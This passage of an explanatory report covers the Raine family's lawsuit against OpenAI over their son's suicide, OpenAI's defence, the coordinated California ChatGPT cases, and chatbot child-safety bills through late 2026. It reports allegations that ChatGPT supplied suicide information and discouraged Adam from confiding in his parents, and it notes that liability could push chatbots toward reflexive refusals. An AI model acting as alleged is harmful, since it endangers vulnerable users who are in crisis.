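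The second alleged removal has a similar problem, because Time describes the February 2025 version as introducing a list of disallowed content that left out self-harm, rather than deleting self-harm from an existing list. The press summary says OpenAI "downgraded the prohibition on encouragement", but the complaint acknowledges that the prohibition was still there. A note added to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the February update aimed at customization and intellectual freedom while keeping guardrails against real harm.

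The lawyers connect the February change to an increase in Adam's use of ChatGPT. By their count, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. A worsening crisis would produce the same pattern even if the rules had stayed the same. It is also unclear how soon the change to the published document altered the behaviour of the model Adam was using.

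The Raines may have a better argument based on the rule OpenAI kept, its ban on enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, as they allege, it broke that rule. This would support their claims of defective design and negligence even without proof that OpenAI meant to weaken its safeguards.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 27 October to have its models pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk and support users' relationships with other people. Both changes address failures that the Raines allege, though OpenAI said the changes made longstanding goals more explicit.

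### The request for memorial records

By then the two sides were also disputing OpenAI's requests for evidence. Time, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had asked for a full list of the people who attended Adam's memorial, footage from the services, and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the requests "despicable".

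The requests have a legal rationale. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and his parents are seeking compensation for the loss of his companionship, so people who knew him are potential witnesses on both points. But a list of his teachers, doctors and close friends would have served that purpose. A list of mourners is much broader and could make people wary of supporting a family that sues. OpenAI later said that it seeks only information relevant to the case.

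### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025, arguing mainly that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law, the company told the court that a full reading of his chats shows this, and that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that Adam had obtained information about suicide from other sources, including another AI service.

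The family mainly disputes the significance of this history, not the history itself. Their amended complaint quotes a message in which Adam told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT need not have been the only cause, and a chatbot should be most careful with a user who has disclosed such a history. Still, the history gives OpenAI a serious argument that Adam might have died without ChatGPT, and a jury would probably need expert evidence to weigh it.

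In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). His parents say they did not know he was suicidal, and that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling them. Both accounts could be true, since a teenager may feel that he has asked for help when nobody around him has understood. The message shows what Adam wrote, and perhaps what he believed, but not what anyone else noticed.

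OpenAI also relies on its count of more than 100 crisis referrals, while Raine says ChatGPT often gave none. As a rough comparison, the lawyers say OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages. Even if every referral answered a different flagged message, 100 referrals would cover about 27 percent of them, and the Washington Post's lower count of 74 would cover about 20 percent. Some flagged messages had low scores and may not have needed a referral. The count also does not address the family's objection that the conversation continued after the referrals, as it does in OpenAI's own example of a failure.

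According to press coverage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable use". OpenAI's terms of use prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of factual information. Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act.

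This looks like the weakest of the defences. OpenAI can hardly claim it did not foresee suicidal users when it had been training its models to respond to them since early 2023. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, which makes it harder to hold a 16-year-old to the terms. The two sides also dispute whether Adam evaded ChatGPT's safeguards or whether OpenAI had made them too weak to protect him.

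The full chats could settle some of this, but not the question of causation. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it had given the transcripts to the court under seal, which means the public cannot read them. On 17 December, OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only a selected portion sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision.

### One judge for all the California cases

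In November 2025, seven other sets of plaintiffs asked for a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that puts similar lawsuits from several courts before one judge. Their petition covered eight cases, including *Raine*. Five concerned deaths, and only two involved minors, Adam and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's post *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The petitioners argued that the cases concerned the same product and would face the same defences, and that separate judges might issue conflicting rulings.

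OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in a case about a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. Meetali Jain's group, which had helped file the Raines' original complaint, represented the petitioners.

Judge Stephen Murphy heard the petition on 30 January 2026 and granted it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, lists 12 cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, number JCCP 5431. These are the original eight cases plus four that plaintiffs added before the hearing. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives 13, probably because the petitioners' updated list included one more case, *Knowlton*. Murphy left *Knowlton* out because he had no sign that the other parties had received proper notice. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death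 lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) has the right number but calls all 12 wrongful death suits, although three of the original eight plaintiffs were suing over harm to themselves.

The order delayed the Raines' case. They had sued more than two months before the petitioners, but Murphy paused every case until a permanent judge took over. Lawyers still had to discuss unresolved requests for evidence, but they could not ask the court to enforce them. The order also made OpenAI's own request for a pause, due on 19 February, unnecessary. Coordination may help the Raines later, since plaintiffs can share the cost of obtaining and studying OpenAI's internal records. The claims remain separate, and each family still has to prove what ChatGPT did in its own case.

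Judge Ethan Schulman took over the proceeding. In August 2026 he appointed four co-lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The plaintiffs had jointly proposed this structure. Schulman warned the lawyers to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they didn't cooperate. By then the defendants included Microsoft.

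The number of cases is still growing. A Canadian mother has sued in California over her daughter's death (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In October 2026, Jain's group, now called Tech Justice Law, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count four new suits by the group and its co-counsel on 14 October and report that the group expects them to join the coordinated proceeding.

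Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, and Florida had done so in June. These cases are in the states' own courts, outside Schulman's proceeding. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public, especially parents, about ChatGPT's safety. They may have an easier task than the Raines, because a deception claim does not generally require proof that the product caused a particular death.

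*Raine* remains pending before Schulman as of early December 2026, with no public sign of a trial date or a settlement. No court has decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. Mondaq notes that Megan Garcia's earlier suit against Character.AI settled before the court reached the merits, so it will not resolve those questions either.

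## What lawmakers and regulators did, September 2025 to December 2026

None of the main federal bills on chatbots and children had become law by early December 2026. California enacted a law sooner, but that law was nearly finished before Raine testified.

### What was already under way

California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025, before Adam died. The legislature passed it days before the Senate hearing. New York enacted a law in May 2025 that requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

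On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The agency used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so it cannot penalise OpenAI through this inquiry alone.

Members of Congress were also asking questions. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*, published two days after the hearing, attributes their interest partly to news coverage of the companies' rules for conversations with children. The day before the hearing, Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* had cited the Raines' lawsuit in a list of questions for senators. This makes it hard to separate the effect of Raine's testimony from that of the lawsuit.

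Three of the four main federal proposals also predate the testimony. According to the official hearing record, Durbin described his AI LEAD Act before any witness spoke, Hawley said he had already introduced a bill to let victims sue, and Blackburn and Blumenthal had been working on the Kids Online Safety Act for three years.

Only the GUARD Act came after the hearing. Hawley introduced it six weeks later, and all of the seven senators who attended except Klobuchar are sponsors. The hearing may well have helped the bill, but neither Raine nor the hearing appears in its findings, the opening section where Congress gives its reasons.

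### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, with Hawley as a co-sponsor. The bill, whose formal purpose is *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), would create a federal right to sue AI companies for harm their systems cause. PolicySoup's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, and an unreasonably dangerous product. A business that deploys another company's system would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

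The Raines are already suing under California law over ChatGPT's design and warnings. The bill would help families like theirs mainly by treating AI systems as products, which would settle whether a chatbot is one. Blumenthal told the hearing that companies defend themselves by calling it a service, which would put it outside product liability. Under the bill, a family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

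The bill would let victims sue to enforce it. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, said of companies that giving victims a day in court "gets their attention in a hurry". The bill also addresses unfair contract terms that limit liability, a problem Jane Doe had described at the hearing.

As of late June 2026, the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 listed no action on the bill since its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin introduced it. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. Durbin retires then, so another senator would have to reintroduce it.

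### The GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would ban minors from using AI companions. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, and entering a birth date would not count as proof. Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human. The bill would also make it an offence to offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to die by suicide or harm themselves.

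The Judiciary Committee changed the bill considerably before approving it on 30 April 2026:

| | As introduced, October 2025 | As reported, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of any general chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Suicide offence protects | Users of any age | Minors only |
| Conduct covered | "encourages, promotes, or coerces" | "solicits, induces, or coerces" |
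| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Some of these changes move the bill away from what Raine wanted. He had told Britt that he did not want ChatGPT to talk to a 20-year-old the way it had talked to Adam, but the offence no longer protects adults. Proving that a chatbot induced a suicide may also be harder than proving that it encouraged one, and much of what the Raines allege is encouragement.

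It is also unclear whether the ban would apply to ChatGPT. The amended definition of an AI companion covers chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, for instance by showing persistent affection or responding to a user's emotional disclosures. That fits the chats the Raines describe quite well, but OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant that some people happen to confide in. If a court rejected that argument, OpenAI would have to exclude teenagers from ChatGPT altogether, even for homework, or give them a version that does not behave like a companion. The suicide offence does not raise this question because it also applies to general chatbots.

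The US attorney general could sue companies that break the age or disclosure rules, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. State attorneys general could seek court orders but not penalties, and families would get no new right to sue. State laws that protect users at least as well would remain in force.

The bill has been on the Senate's calendar, the list of bills ready for a floor vote, since 11 May 2026. The bill tracker wtfvote.us (*GUARD Act*) listed no later action as of June. Representatives Moore of Utah and Foushee introduced a House companion, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), on the day the Senate committee approved its version.

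### The Kids Online Safety Act and Hawley's bills

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, an obligation known as a duty of care. Blumenthal named bullying, eating disorders and suicide as such harms. Under the version he and Blackburn introduced in 2025, the Federal Trade Commission would enforce this duty. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3, but it failed in the House. Blumenthal blamed technology companies for that failure.

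The House passed a package of child safety measures by a wide margin on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On 5 August, a Senate committee voted unanimously to send KOSA to the floor, Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The committee advanced four proposals that day, covering addictive design and chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers still had to agree on a text.

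KOSA began as a response to social media. At the hearing, Blumenthal suggested adding chatbot measures to it or passing them separately, so he apparently thought the existing text was not enough for a case like Adam's.

Hawley did not name the liability bill he mentioned at the hearing, but said it would let every victim and victim's parent take the companies to court. Two measures he has worked on with Durbin are easier to trace. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that they introduced a bill on 16 November 2026 to stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force cases about minors harmed online into private arbitration. The other would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly helped it happen. It has a realistic route into law because it is part of a package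 of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. It would not cover a death like Adam's.

The arbitration bill addresses an issue Jane Doe raised in her testimony, but Hawley argued for it at a hearing about Roblox, a gaming platform. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told senators there that a right to sue means little if the case ends in secret arbitration. This is less of a problem for the Raines, whose case is in open court.

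Other senators have introduced narrower chatbot bills. Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, proposed the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026, citing children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A month later, senators Kim and Husted proposed a bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

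There is no sign that the committee called Altman to answer Raine's questions. The printed hearing record contains written answers from the five witnesses and none from OpenAI. Blackburn raised the possibility of a subpoena, but she was addressing Meta.

### California and other states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT, with its memory feature, probably qualifies, though OpenAI could dispute this. A company that runs such a chatbot must:

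- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could be misled
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours by default, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals it made and what protocols it uses to respond to suicidal thoughts

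Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees.

The annual report partly addresses Raine's complaint, in his written testimony, that OpenAI does not tell regulators about users at risk. But a count of referrals is a poor measure of safety, because the family mainly objects to what ChatGPT wrote after the referrals. The law also requires a protocol for preventing harmful content, so a dispute like the Raines' would depend on whether that protocol was adequate. The law does not expressly require the protocol to work every time.

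Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. The bill, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. Newsom said that he shared its aim but that its broad restrictions could unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI at all. AB 1064 came closest to turning Raine's demand for a guarantee of safety into law. Newsom's objection had merit, because a developer can make harmful answers rare but can hardly show that a language model is incapable of giving one.

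States continued to legislate in 2026. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes them as filling a gap left by Congress. By August, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank.

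McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies were trying to write the state rules to exempt some of their key products. A law that exempted general assistants, for example, could cover Character.AI but leave out ChatGPT, which Adam used.

Attorneys general can also act without new chatbot laws, as Florida and eight other states did when they sued OpenAI in 2026 over its safety claims.

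### Attempts to override state laws

Raine opposed stopping states from regulating AI. The Senate had already rejected one attempt in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill.

The White House tried again that December with an executive order by President Trump, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law overriding them. The draft must not override lawful state rules on child safety, but the order does not clearly extend this exception to the task force's lawsuits.

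By June 2026 the administration had offered to support two child safety measures, KOSA and federal age verification, and a bill against unauthorised digital replicas of people if Congress would block state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither plan had become law by early December.

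Ambrose argues that differing state rules would make compliance harder for companies without reliably protecting children. This is a reasonable argument for one national standard, but it does not justify a weak one. The GUARD Act avoids most of the problem by setting a minimum that states can exceed, although companies would still face rules that vary by state.

### The arguments over regulation

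Age assurance is probably the most contested measure. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media asked the senators for "robust age assurance" and no AI companions for minors, and Megan Garcia also wanted age checks. Ambrose considers age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media regulation. Free speech groups objected to the White House's June offer, which included age assurance. A company cannot identify minors without checking adults too, so adults would have to give up some privacy or anonymity to discuss personal matters with a companion chatbot.

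The GUARD Act's sponsors tried to limit the privacy risk of age checks. The bill would let companies collect only the data they need, bar them from sharing or selling it, and require them to delete it when they no longer need it. Companies could also rely on an age check by an app store or phone operating system, so a user might not have to send an identity document to the chatbot company. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because somebody still has to check the user's age.

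Parental control is also disputed. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to that federal bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Relying on parents has limits because many do not know what their children use. Torney told the hearing that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, while only 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI.

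Blumenthal argued that holding a chatbot's maker responsible is not censorship, because the chatbot is a commercial product with a design fault. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association similarly said that the problem was the functions that keep children engaged, not the content. This argument works well for rules on reminders, memory or simulated affection, but less well for a rule on what a chatbot may write about suicide, which is plainly about content. The GUARD Act's drafters seem to have expected a challenge. They describe protecting children as "a compelling governmental interest", a phrase from the test that courts apply to restrictions on speech, and the committee added a clause to preserve the rest of the law if a court strikes down part of it.

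A ban could also cut teenagers off from help. Newsom wrote in his veto message that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely, and Ambrose warns against depriving children of useful tools. Raine sees little help to lose, arguing in his written answers that chats about self-harm replace people who could step in. He may be right about Adam, but a teenager with nobody to talk to could lose a source of help. Prinstein pointed out that there is little research on the long-term effects, so neither side can be very confident.

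Liability could have a similar effect without any ban. A company that fears a lawsuit over every conversation about suicide may post a hotline number and refuse to continue, even when continuing to talk might help the user more. Durbin argues that companies will change only when harmful conduct costs them money. Raine would accept the refusals, at least for minors.

How lawmakers define fault could greatly affect how chatbots reply to suicidal users. A law against inducing suicide leaves room for a sympathetic reply that points the user towards help, while a law that made companies liable for any bad outcome would encourage them to keep their chatbots silent. The AI LEAD Act's defective-design test falls somewhere between the two, because a jury would have to decide which kind of reply was reasonably safe.

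Better testing would help settle some of these disputes, but Torney told Senator Chris Coons in written answers that companies' terms of service create legal uncertainty for outside researchers who test chatbots.

| What Raine asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A guarantee that ChatGPT is safe, or GPT-4o's withdrawal | No guarantee. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, citing low use. |
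| No discussion of suicide or self-harm with minors | Partly enacted: California requires a prevention protocol and referrals. The GUARD Act would punish inducing minors to self-harm. |
| Parental controls as a minimum | OpenAI introduced them voluntarily. Federal requirements are only proposed. |
| Altman's testimony to Congress | No sign that the committee called him. |
| Mandatory safety testing | No federal requirement enacted. |
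| Real penalties | Partly enacted: Californians can sue under SB 243. The AI LEAD and GUARD Acts are pending. |
| No use of fine print to hide harm to children | Proposed: the Hawley–Durbin arbitration bill. |
| No federal block on state regulation | Congress has not passed one, but proposals continue. |
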